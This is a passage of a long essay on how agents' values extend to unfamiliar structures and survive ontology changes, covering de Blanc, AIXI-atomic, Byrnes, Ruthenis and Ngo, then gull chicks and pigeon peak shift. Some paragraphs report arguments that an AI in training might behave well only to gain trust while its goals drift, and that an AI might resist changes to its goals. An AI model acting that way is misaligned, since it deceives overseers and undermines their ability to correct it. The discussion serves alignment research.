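The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has arrived. The second goal, to be three squares from the left, is less clear. The procedure sends the agent to the fourth square and gives the third square half as much value, but someone with that goal might have preferred the third.

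Even the best maps simulate the middle of the corridor badly. An agent that moves right from new square 2 always reaches new square 3. The simulation in the old ontology starts from old square 2, moves to old square 3 and translates the result back. This puts a probability of only 0.28 on new square 3 and 0.72 on new square 4. The error adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total.

Suppose that in the old ontology some action could lead to a state in which the ghosts are happy. If φ matched no new state to that one, the simulated probability of reaching it would be zero, and the formula's total would be infinite. The procedure therefore has to find some counterpart for happy ghosts, however poor. Demski objects to translation between ontologies partly because there may be no good translation. In that case, Demski would want the method to fail gracefully rather than use the best one available.

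De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also doesn't cover continuous worlds, new sensors or time steps of different lengths. De Blanc suggests another approach, in which the agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must generalise them to the rest. This is close to the problem of extending values from familiar structures to new ones, and de Blanc leaves it open.

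In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm when so many philosophical questions were unsettled. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. If p gives two outcomes probabilities of 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, D(p ‖ q) is 0.51 but D(q ‖ p) is 0.37. De Blanc treats the actual tables as true and the simulated ones as approximations, which determines which distribution comes first but doesn't explain why this measure is the right one for translating values.

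### Agents that cannot abandon their ontology

De Blanc's agent accepts the new ontology and then has to translate its goal. One reader on LessWrong objected that some agents could never accept a new ontology. Suppose the designers write an agent's utility function in the same ontology as its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The agent can then consider only hypotheses stated in the old terms. It will build an explanation of what it sees from those terms if they are rich enough, and otherwise become more and more confused. Its utility function applies in either case, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind.

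Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can consider is that its camera is receiving results from a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that is simulating a quantum universe. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to maximise the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

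We would say that no such computer or diamond exists. But the agent's goal is still about them, and nothing it sees will change this. Arbital points out that it would behave in the same way if it could believe in universes made of quarks but gave them all the same utility, because it found no basic carbon atoms in them. To see why, let p be the probability that the universe is made of classical atoms, and let N(a) be the amount of diamond the agent would then expect if it did a. For any two actions a and b,

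EU(a) − EU(b) = p[N(a) − N(b)]

The quark universes cancel out because they are worth the same whatever the agent does. So p changes the size of the difference in expected value between actions, but not which action is better. An agent with p = 10⁻³⁰ therefore makes the same choices as one that is certain, provided its actions don't have different effects on p.

The agent that doubted the law against adjacent As had ordinary As to lose, so it investigated the law only when the possible gain was large enough. AIXI-atomic has nothing else to lose, so if it thinks one of its actions is even slightly more likely to produce diamond outside the supposed simulation, it will take that action whatever this does to our universe. If it can find no such action, the preference doesn't affect what it does. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how the agent would behave.

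Of all these examples, AIXI-atomic shows most clearly how valuing basic parts could make an agent act for the sake of things that don't exist. However, it depends on an unusual design, in which the agent has a hand-written utility function and a prior that excludes the truth. In Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, the agent also keeps its original ontology, but it avoids this strange result by treating microscopic physics as a more detailed account of that ontology. It could keep valuing carbon atoms after learning that they have nuclei.

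Critics have made a similar point in the comments on Arbital's article. One argued that however an agent first learned what a programmer is, it could use the same method to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. A later comment called the whole problem an artefact of the diamond example, arguing that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand, which everyone agrees wouldn't work for a real AI. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought this a strange way to describe it.

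### Physics without a lowest level

Carbon atoms are made of nuclei and electrons, nuclei contain protons, and protons are made of quarks. If this series reached a lowest level, an agent could state its values in terms of that level once and for all. But we can't assume that the series ends, because there may be something beneath quarks, and physicists don't yet have an established theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics.

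A deeper objection is that the theories physicists use at different scales may not form a single hierarchy. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that the relation between two theories is often too abrupt for one to just replace the other. For example, sunlight forms bright curved lines at the bottom of a swimming pool. The ray theory of light predicts where the lines are but makes them infinitely bright. The wave theory gives them a finite brightness and adds fine fringes, but physicists still use the pattern of rays to make sense of the result.

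This matters for agents that value high-level things, such as de Blanc's machine with a temperature as its goal. No single description in terms of small parts covers everything that has a temperature. In a simple gas, temperature is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion, so the machine might redefine its goal in those terms. But a box containing only light can also have a temperature, and the redefined goal doesn't apply to it because it has no molecules, although the original goal does.

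The objection does little to weaken the claim that values extend from building blocks to structures, because building blocks belong to an agent's ontology, which can include them even if physics has none. But the objection does weaken the idea that an agent's preferences already cover everything that could exist. Each new ontology lets the agent describe new structures, and if there is no final ontology, the agent may have to keep deciding how much to value new structures.

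An agent may also use several ontologies at once. Del Rivo (2024) points out in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* that humans do this, and that there is no reason to suppose another agent must have exactly one. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably think about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry, but nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with multi-level models.

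Describing a goal at several levels could make an agent's values more stable. If its goal were about diamond as a hard, sparkling material, it could replace its theory of atoms without changing the goal. But the descriptions can conflict. Neopentane counts as diamond in the atomic description but obviously not in the everyday one, so an agent that used both would need another rule to decide between them, and the values it assigns to carbon atoms don't supply one.

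Even without a lowest level, not every concept is at risk. Wentworth's point about trees still holds, because a pattern that is useful for prediction can appear in many ontologies, whatever each treats as basic. Goals about such patterns are more likely to survive a change in physics than goals about the smallest things the agent knows of.

### Thought experiments as evidence

A thought experiment can show that something is possible. AIXI-atomic's goal follows from its design, so AIXI-atomic is a counterexample to the idea that every intelligent agent will lose interest in its goals once evidence suggests that the things they refer to don't exist. A thought experiment can also show that a goal is incomplete. For example, "count the carbon atoms" seems complete until someone asks whether to include carbon-14.

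A thought experiment can't show how common such agents are, because its author chooses what the agent is like. Demski's ghost believer has a problem because Demski made nearly all of their values depend on ghosts. Whether people or trained systems are like this is an empirical question.

Authors also choose examples where readers will probably agree on the answer. *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the usual cases for making it moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them, and offers one that its author doesn't know how to resolve. De Blanc judged the corridor result by whether it matched intuition. This is a reasonable check when everyone has the same intuition, but success in an easy case is weak evidence that the method would work in a hard one.

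The researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked on harder cases. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes this work as a study of how to extend concepts sensibly to new situations, such as learning that the world obeys special relativity. One of his examples is an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time. Everyone shares the same time in Newton's physics, but in Einstein's, a clock moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light runs at 60 per cent of the normal rate, as measured from Earth.

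If the agent measures pleasure by Earth's clocks, it should send happy people on very fast journeys, because someone who lives 80 years by their own clock would then be alive for about 133 Earth years. If it measures pleasure by each person's own clock and cares about the next hundred Earth years, it should keep everyone at home, because a traveller would experience only 60 years in that time. Over a lifetime spent at the speed of an airliner, the two measures differ by less than a thousandth of a second. An agent could therefore learn either goal from the same ordinary human lives, and we can't work out which one it would learn by thinking harder about the example.

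## Accounts of how a learning agent's values reach new structures

A learning agent gets its values from experience of a limited number of situations, not from a combination rule that someone wrote into it, so whether those values extend to towers that would fall, or to strangers it will never meet, depends on how it learned them. Three AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes, Thane Ruthenis and Richard Ngo, have proposed accounts of this process. They argue mainly from examples and from what people are like, not from experiments. All three expect values to spread to new things, but none describes an agent that starts by valuing the most basic parts of its world.

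### Liking only what one can conceive of

Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes an agent that learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to get more reward. The designers write a reward function that scores what happens. The agent learns a world-model and a value function, which estimates how good each prospect is. A planner looks for actions that lead to prospects with a high value. The value function takes the world-model's latent variables as input, so it can give a value to an idea as abstract as "differentiate both sides of the equation".

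Byrnes concludes that an agent can like or dislike only concepts already in its world-model. Someone can like football because they have a concept of it, but they can't like or plan to bring about a pattern of sights and sounds they have never conceived of, even if they would find it rewarding when they came across it. People can, however, like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no simple reward function could assess.

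| | Can the reward function score it? | Can the value function score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eating sweets | Yes | Yes |
| A pattern the agent has never conceived of | Yes, if it occurs | No |
| The idea that the universe is infinite | No | Yes |

One reader replied that thinking can extend the value function. Someone who has never heard of football but has played another sport can imagine a new game and form an opinion of it. The reader wasn't sure how many basic concepts this would take, or whether that question has a definite answer.

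Another reader asked whether a person who loves two kinds of cat already likes a third kind that they would love but have never heard of. Byrnes answered that the person neither likes nor dislikes it until they think of it. Likewise, few people would say that they found their boyfriend cute before they knew he existed.

The disagreement is partly about what "like" means. The child's rule gives the 29-point tower a value even if the child has never pictured it, and this is a preference in the evaluative sense. Byrnes is interested in what an agent will plan for, and an agent can't plan for a tower that its world-model doesn't yet represent. So a combination rule may determine what an agent would like, but the agent can act on that preference only after it has imagined the structure. This is a weak limit on a capable agent, which can imagine a great many structures.

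A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* doubted that an ordinary neural network would have a separate value for each concept, and suggested it might compute a single value from its whole internal state. Byrnes accepted the point and made the more modest claim that an agent could value "she is differentiating both sides of the equation" differently from "she is writing down a bunch of funny symbols", even if the camera image were the same. If the commenter is right, such a network may have no values for individual parts that a rule could combine.

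The commenter also suggested treating the value function as expected utility in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which assigns values to events. Under that theory, an agent would assign no value to a structure it was certain could not exist.

Even when an agent has the right concepts, its rewards may not determine which of them it values. If it loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, it could learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught. The two values match in every case it has experienced, just as the plain and penalised counts match on every legal string. An agent can also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes mentions the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but was coming down with flu.

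### Compassion for those out of sight

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes proposes a way for learning to attach value to something unobservable. In a thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers Byrnes a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse in exchange for pressing a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens. The aliens are so far away that no signal from them could ever arrive, and nobody would know what Byrnes had done. Byrnes would refuse. The refusal needs explaining because Byrnes has never met an alien, and these aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling.

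The proposed explanation has three parts:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to the faces, voices and touch of other people.
2. While they are responding, a second detector learns which of the person's thoughts go with the presence of other people.
3. When nobody is there, the second detector stops learning but keeps working. It can respond to the mere thought of someone suffering, which then feels unpleasant.

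Without the pause in learning, people could gradually unlearn their compassion for anyone who wasn't in the room. Byrnes contrasts people with an AI whose rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. Such an AI isn't penalised for harm that nobody discovers, so it gradually learns that this harm is acceptable.

If Byrnes is right, people can come to care about things that are forever out of reach, as claimed. The thought of an alien in pain is enough like the thought of a person in pain to set off the same response, so people come to care about the alien through this resemblance rather than by adding up the values of its parts.

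The mechanism is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes calls the description oversimplified. One commenter objected that for most of history people felt little compassion even for suffering in front of them. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter gave more credit to culture and to explicit reasoning, such as utilitarianism. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses a related danger, that an AI with human-like social instincts could end up with the wrong "moral circle", the set of beings it cares about.

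An AI without such instincts might extend its values in stranger ways. Suppose its designers find the concept of human flourishing in its world-model and make the AI desire it. A new technology then creates a situation that fits some of the concept's associations but not others. Byrnes suggests that the AI might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that start out with no value, and so become indifferent to the new structures even though it could describe them perfectly well.

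Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When people ask whether a strange situation counts as flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, which the AI doesn't have. The same commenter replied that models such as Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unusual situations, using moral intuitions that they acquired somehow. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection, that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a futuristic scenario isn't really new to a language model.

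### Goals inferred from habits

Ruthenis's *Value Formation* begins with an agent that has many heuristics, simple rules that each respond to some part of its world-model. One might make the agent back away from spiders, and another might guide its moves in chess. Evolution or training shaped these rules because they tended to bring rewards, but the agent doesn't know this.

The agent then acquires a general ability to solve problems. It can search for actions that would bring a given part of its world-model to a target value. Ruthenis argues that training would not simply make reward the target. The agent may have no concept of what its training rewards, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Pursuing reward directly would also bypass everything the agent had learned as heuristics.

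The agent studies its own heuristics by noticing when they operate, imagining situations that would trigger them, and working out what each one seems to be for. Each goal it infers consists of a part of the world-model and a target value. The chess heuristic yields the goal of winning at chess, regardless of why training rewarded winning.

A long list of such goals is slow to consult, the goals can conflict, and they may not apply in unfamiliar places. The agent therefore combines them into fewer, more abstract goals, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. Suppose one habit keeps the windows shut, another keeps the fire lit, and together they keep a room at about 20 degrees. The agent may conclude that it wanted a warm room all along. Ruthenis stresses that the agent then stops caring about the original targets, so it will open the windows if the room gets too hot.

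Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and loved expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, he concludes that what he really values is anything that signifies high status. He would now exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne without hesitation, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Some invented numbers show how his values change:

| | As a child | As an adult, where people admire his car | As an adult, where everyone has the same car |
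|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Silk pillows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yacht | No opinion | 9 | 9 |

Compilation counts against the claim that values on parts extend to everything made from them, because the agent stops valuing the parts for their own sake. The adult values the car only as long as it brings status, so anyone who predicted his choices from his childhood values would get them wrong. Ruthenis's agent also starts with heuristics about fairly abstract things, such as spiders and chess, rather than with values on atoms or other basic parts.

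Yet the new goals can apply to more things than the old ones. The adult can judge anything that might bring status, including yachts, which the child had no opinion about. Ruthenis similarly compares someone who knows only the norms of a small culture with a utilitarian who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Only the utilitarian would know how to make moral judgements in an alien civilisation. Compilation could therefore give an agent preferences about many structures it will never encounter, but these preferences come from the abstract goal it has settled on.

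The result can also depend on the order of events. Suppose someone enjoys looking at spiders and reading about them, but is afraid when one is near, and all three attitudes are equally strong. If they live where spiders are rare, they may combine the first two attitudes into "I like spiders". After moving to a country with many spiders, they discover the fear and may decide that they like spiders only from a distance. If they had lived among spiders from the start, they might have concluded that spiders are quite interesting but too frightening. The unique-extension theorem allows only one value for each structure, but it takes the values of the parts and the rules for combining them as fixed, and compilation can change both.

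Some heuristics can interfere with compilation, such as a believer's refusal to consider a world without spirits. People may also skip compilation by adopting an ideology with ready-made answers. Ruthenis concludes that an agent's final goals might have little to do with the heuristics it started with. The order of compilation might matter less for an AI whose training has finished, because its original heuristics would stay unchanged and it could repeat the process.

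Compilation may also never get very far. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. Their values are spread throughout the organism and are often inconsistent, and a feeling such as fear can suddenly take over. Language models get most of their values from human texts, which express many different goals. Ruthenis accepts that some values may stay separate, such as a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma.

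### When a valued concept fails

An agent can also undo a compilation. Suppose a smoker's habit conflicts with the wish to stay healthy. If the desire to smoke came from wanting to relax and feel cool, the smoker can return to those two goals and look for another way to meet them, such as the stylish fidget toy Ruthenis suggests.

The same method offers an answer to ontological crises, which Ruthenis divides into two extreme cases with a range of others between them. In an ontology expansion, the agent learns that something it values consists of smaller parts. Someone who cares whether a friend is happy can learn about cells and bacteria without changing this goal. As long as the friend is happy, they may not care how the bacteria in the friend's gut are arranged. So an agent that values a whole need not value its newly discovered parts, although it could value them for a separate reason,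 such as finding certain patterns of bacteria beautiful.

In an ontology break, nothing in the new world-model corresponds to what the agent valued. The agent then returns to the goals from which it compiled the value. Someone who loses faith in God may remember wanting a higher purpose, or a sense of belonging, and look for these elsewhere. If the earlier goals also concerned things that don't exist, the agent may have to ignore them. Ruthenis doubts that all of them would, because many are probably about the agent's own mental actions, which are certainly real.

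Many cases fall in between. People who stop believing in souls can transfer most of their concern to minds, perhaps with a little anguish. A more ordinary example is finding out that a friend is very different from the person you imagined.

This gives one way to decide among the possible reactions of Demski's ghost believer. The believer should keep honesty if they valued it before they connected it with ghosts, and drop it if they valued it only to please the ghosts. But this works only if the earlier values still exist. Ruthenis suggests that, in people, the original values may disappear once a compiled value receives the rewards that used to maintain them, so a lifelong believer might have no earlier values to return to.

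On this account, an agent that accepts a better ontology stops valuing things that don't exist in that ontology. AIXI-atomic kept its impossible goal only because it could not accept that carbon atoms have parts.

### Alice, Bob and people in general

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a similar process called value systematisation, in which an agent learns to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader values. Scientists do this with beliefs when they explain many separate observations with one theory. Ngo also compares it to grokking, in which a neural network that seems to have stopped improving on its training data starts to generalise much better after further training.

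Systematisation trades off simplicity against conservatism, meaning keeping one's existing values. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to see honesty and kindness mainly as ways to increase welfare. The result is simple and covers many new cases, but it requires them to accept conclusions that most people reject. The urge to systematise is weak in other areas. For example, few people look for a principle behind their taste in food. Ngo thinks AIs may systematise less than humans, because artificial neural networks have more room to store complicated values and more data to learn from.

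By the time Ngo published this account, Ruthenis had given up the idea that training would build in an overriding drive to unify values. Ruthenis now thought instead that agents translate their values into more abstract terms because these are easier to reason with. Someone who likes Alice and Bob might summarise this as liking people. An ideal agent would keep the summary instrumental, using it only to help Alice and Bob. Humans sometimes forget that the summary is instrumental and start to value people in general for their own sake.

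Suppose a trade deal would make each of a million people, including Alice and Bob, better off by 1 point. A gift would make Alice and Bob better off by 2 points each and help nobody else.

| What the agent values in itself | Trade deal | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone equally | 1,000,000 | 4 |

If the gift weren't available, both agents would support the trade deal, and both might say that they cared about the economy. They choose differently when helping everyone is no longer the best way to help Alice and Bob. Only the second agent cares about strangers for their own sake, including those neither agent will ever hear of.

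Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect world-model could keep its original values in this way. But real agents' world-models are imperfect, and learning a more abstract idea often changes the concepts it builds on. Before Darwin, people had a vague notion that organisms were well suited to their surroundings, and evolutionary theory changed what this meant. Similarly, someone with separate rules against lying and against hurting people may have no definite answer when the rules conflict. A more general principle could give them one, but it would also change the rules.

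Ruthenis and Ngo discussed their disagreement using the example of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Ruthenis argued that learning what the whole machine does would give this person no reason to want anything different. Ngo replied that the person might come to care about whichever gear moves the piston, especially if the original gear repaired itself by constantly replacing its atoms, because it would then be hard to say which gear was the original. Ruthenis thought this person would be discovering what they had valued all along, not changing their values.

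The exchange ended in partial agreement. Ngo held that agents will systematise if they value simplicity, or if they have an incomplete ontology and want definite preferences across many situations. Ruthenis accepted that this happens but doubted that the wish for simplicity is usually strong enough to override other values, and pointed out that the simplest values are no values at all. Ruthenis's later view fits the claim better than *Value Formation* does, because under it the original values survive when the agent adopts more abstract ones.

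People's habit of deriving particular judgements from general principles seems to depend partly on education, so it may not be an automatic result of intelligence. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people stories about harmless but shocking acts and asked them to explain why the acts were wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania justified their answers easily, whereas working-class adults a few blocks away were often puzzled that anyone would ask for a reason.

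Training can also narrow an agent's values, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and its designers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear. The AI would then no longer value land or energy for their own sake.

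### From simpler representations to simpler goals

Ngo has also set out an argument that learning could end with an AI that values a tiny, meaningless pattern and tries to fill the universe with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls such patterns "molecular squiggles". Ngo presents the argument as an attempt to express Yudkowsky's ideas, without fully endorsing it. It has three premises:

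1. As agents become more intelligent, they compress their representations.
2. The simplest goals add up many separate contributions over a very wide area.
3. As AIs become more intelligent, their goals will therefore move towards goals of this kind.

The first premise rests on the idea that intelligence consists largely of finding patterns. Someone who notices that a row of a million cells alternates between A and B can store that fact instead of a million letters.

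Under the second premise, a goal is simpler if the agent can score each piece separately, as with the plain count of As. It is also simpler if its limits are easy to define. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" requires defining a room, including whether doorways count as part of it. Ngo suggests that "in our lightcone", roughly the part of the universe that we could ever affect, is a clearer limit.

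The third premise could hold even if training would penalise an AI for making squiggles, because an AI that knew it was in training might behave well so that people would come to trust it. Many different long-term goals would then produce the same good behaviour, and pressure towards simplicity could change the AI's goal without changing its behaviour. Ngo sees a partial precedent in utilitarians who value only pleasure, some of whom would like to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces it most efficiently.

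If the argument succeeds, an agent would end up valuing small parts and having a rule that adds up those values. It would resemble the agent that counts As, except that it would have learned these values rather than started with them.

In a reply, Yudkowsky said that the patterns needn't be small or simple, since giant mechanical clocks would be just as worthless. Small patterns are likely if an agent's goal counts objects regardless of their size, because the agent can make more of them from the same material. If it gets 1 point for each clock, a kilogram of metal yields 1 point as a single clock and 1,000 points as clocks weighing a gram each. This reasoning doesn't require the agent's goals to become simpler over time. Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would use most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said this could be wrong by a factor of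 ten or even a hundred.

The main objection to Ngo's argument is that a compressed representation doesn't make the goal itself simple. Let f be the function that turns what an agent sees, o, into a few useful features, and let U be the function that scores those features. The value of what the agent sees is then

V(o) = U(f(o))

Suppose the agent wants to see as many dogs as possible. The relevant feature is the number of dogs, and U just returns that number, so the goal looks extremely simple, although f may need a huge network to recognise dogs of every shape in any light. Pressure to make U short gives the agent no reason to prefer squiggles to dogs, because it already has a short way to represent dogs.

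Ngo answered that the representation of a dog should include everything the agent uses to recognise one, such as fur, noses and barking, because otherwise every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple. The critic replied that this makes the concept of a dog complicated, even though forming it takes considerable intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the first premise.

Another critic imagined an AI that has to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. Once it learns about even numbers, it can describe its goal in fewer words, but it will accept the same numbers as before. A third critic pointed out that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog's goals are more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand.

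Ngo's best reply concerns goals that no longer make sense. Someone who believes the Earth is flat may want to reach its edge. To keep this exact goal after learning that the Earth is round, they would have to represent a world with different physics and a vast conspiracy to fake photographs from space. It would be simpler to adopt a related goal, such as going into space or reaching a pole. Something similar can happen with concepts that are only untidy. A person who values air has to decide which other mixtures count once they learn that air is a mixture of gases. They may find it easier to value gases in general.

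This reply shows that a change of ontology can change a goal, which the example of even numbers leaves out, but not that the new goal will be about a tiny pattern. The goal of going into space is no closer to making squiggles than the goal of reaching the edge of the Earth was. Ngo has also noted that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximise human flourishing" might be nearly as simple for it as a goal about molecules. An agent with goals about abstract computations might not care about physical patterns except as a means of computing.

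Which goals are simple depends on the agent's ontology, and some may be simple only because the ontology is wrong. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes applies this to the goal of helping people achieve their own goals, which sounds simple if everyone has a fixed set of goals. But people's goals are partly undetermined and others can change them, and it is very hard to draw a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them.

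A more hopeful possibility is that learning leads towards goodness. In *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether goodness is a natural abstraction, one participant suggests that language models "grokked" what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that earlier models only mirrored human values. Byrnes instead expects that most common-sense intuitions about what is good rest on confused concepts that a better understanding would destroy, but admits to having no crisp argument for this.

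### Reasons for goals to stay complicated

Ngo later weakened the first premise. An intelligent agent needs simple theories, but it also needs quick access to facts. A park ranger who learns about evolution could in principle forget many details about animals and work them out again, but remembering them is more useful. The theory organises the ranger's knowledge without reducing the amount of it. Ngo therefore replaced compression with "systematicity", the degree to which an agent could derive its detailed representations from a few simple ones.

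Ngo still expects this pressure to affect goals as well as beliefs, because an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep finding borderline cases. If it settles each case separately, its goals become more and more complicated, so it has a reason to look for a principle that covers them all.

The strongest pressure against simpler goals may come from the agent itself. An agent with complicated goals would usually not want simpler ones, because pursuing them would do less for its current goals. Ngo thinks an AI might even accept being less intelligent to avoid such a change. If AIs are even roughly as conservative as people, they would resist becoming squiggle-makers.

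This led Ngo to propose thinking of an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents with different concerns and even different ontologies. The smallest have very limited goals. One might get 1 point if the agent picks up a cup within the next second, nothing if it doesn't, and minus 10 if it knocks the cup over. Larger decisions come from cooperation between such parts. A part that can't follow a clever plan in the planner's terms might still object that such plans usually fail.

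A critic replied that such a coalition would be unstable, because its members might choose a leader at random and then act on that leader's utility function. Ngo thinks this would waste most of the benefits of cooperation, and compares it to a country that falls into dictatorship and is then overtaken by others. Ngo accepts that coalitions and agents like AIXI would become alike at the limit of intelligence, but thinks that limit is well past what Ngo counts as superintelligence. Below that limit, a coalition may have no single rule for combining its members' values. The value it gives to an unfamiliar structure could then depend on which members can represent the structure and on the bargain they reach.

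## Experiments with artificial stimuli: animals and neural networks

Experimenters can test whether an evaluation extends beyond natural cases by making something that does not occur in nature and measuring the response. Gull chicks, pigeons, image classifiers and the models that score chatbots' answers have all responded more strongly to some artificial cases than to the cases that shaped their responses. A peck rate or a network's output is a score, so these experiments are mainly evidence about caring in the evaluative sense.

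### Gull chicks and the striped rod

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Niko Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate responses like this one depend on only a few features of a situation. A robin defending its territory attacks a bundle of red breast feathers but ignores a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is still brown. Gull chicks will also peck at cherries and red rubber soles. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, Tinbergen (1955) printed a letter from a ten-year-old girl about a tame young gull by the sea that walked up to her little sister and pecked hard at a red scab on the sister's knee.

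In the robin's case, a crude object draws a stronger response than a realistic one that lacks the important feature. More surprisingly, an artificial object can draw a stronger response than the real thing. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and found that the chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, which looked quite unlike a head.

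Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the effect statistically, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did, using a closely related species. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks each saw the rod, a flat card model of an adult's head, and a card model of the head's underside, in random order. On average, they pecked 21.7 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 times at the head. The averages were 20.9 and 10.4 in a second experiment, and 22.0 and 20.1 in a third, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The card head was a reasonable substitute for a gull, because other chicks pecked at about the same rate whether the head was flat, solid or real.

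The second experiment also tested the rod's features one at a time, by adding each of them to the card head.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Difference from the plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.41 | |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.50 | 0.09 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.05 | 0.64 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.94 | 3.53 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.09 | 6.68 |
| Striped red rod | 20.91 | 10.50 |

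The four separate differences add up to 10.94, close to the rod's 10.50. So the chicks responded to a combination of features that no gull has ever had almost as if they were adding up the features, much as the plain count adds up As.

The third experiment doesn't fit this rule. In it, Ross-Smith gave the card head three of the rod's features at a time. By the rule, a head with a long, thin, red bill without stripes should have got about 4 more pecks than the plain head, but it got 6 fewer. The plain head's peck rate was almost twice its rate in the second experiment, perhaps because the chicks were seeing so many exciting models. So a chick's peck rate depends on what else it has seen, and we can't treat it as a fixed value for each object.

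Increasing rod thickness or stripe width strengthened the chicks' preference only up to a point. Ross-Smith tried rods of seven diameters from 1 to 12 millimetres. The chicks pecked most at those of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, about 18.6 times, and only 15.7 times at the thickest. They also tended to prefer stripes 2 or 3 millimetres wide.

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) re-examined Tinbergen's experiment on the colour of the gull's bill patch, which did not involve the rod. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that they prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his design, in which the red model had appeared more often than the others, and adjusted the data without repeating the experiment. Ten Cate and colleagues tested this with replicas of the models. Red was the favourite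 when the chicks saw every model equally often, but not when they saw red more often than the other colours, so Tinbergen's correction was roughly right.

### Preferences that stay hidden

Some animals prefer features that their own species lacks. Ross-Smith mentions the least auklet, a small seabird whose females prefer males with crests, although no male of their species has one. Males of two related species do, so the parts exist, but not in this combination. Likewise, females of one South American frog species prefer mating calls with an extra sound at the end, which their own males never make.

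One explanation is that these preferences are by-products. Evolution shapes an animal's senses to respond well to the things its ancestors met, but its response to anything else depends on how its nervous system happens to work. The preference has no effect until the right stimulus appears, just as two utilities can agree on every legal string and differ on AAAA. Biologists have reproduced such biases in simple neural network models. Another explanation is that the preference is useful for something else. Some female fish prefer red mates even where the males aren't red, possibly because red is a sign of nutritious food.

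Both explanations are compatible with the claim that values extend to unrealised structures. But if the second is right, the auklet's preference for crests might come from a value attached to something other than mates, in which case the values auklets place on a male's ordinary parts would not predict it.

### Peak shift in pigeons

Learning can also produce a preference for something more extreme than any rewarded example. In an experiment published in 1959, the psychologist H. M. Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some of the birds also saw a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560 nanometres, and got no food for pecking at it. When Hanson tested these birds on a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never earned them food. Livesey and McLaren (2009) describe this effect, called peak shift, as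 widely and consistently reported in animal learning.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had already suggested how such a shift could arise. Reward makes an animal more inclined to respond to the rewarded colour and, to a lesser extent, to similar colours. The absence of reward makes it less inclined to respond to the other colour and those near it. The animal's actual response is the difference between the two. Suppose that, for wavelengths w between 530 and 570 nanometres, the two tendencies are

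E(w) = 100 − (w − 550)²/10

I(w) = 60 − (w − 560)²/20

where E is the tendency to respond and I the tendency to hold back.

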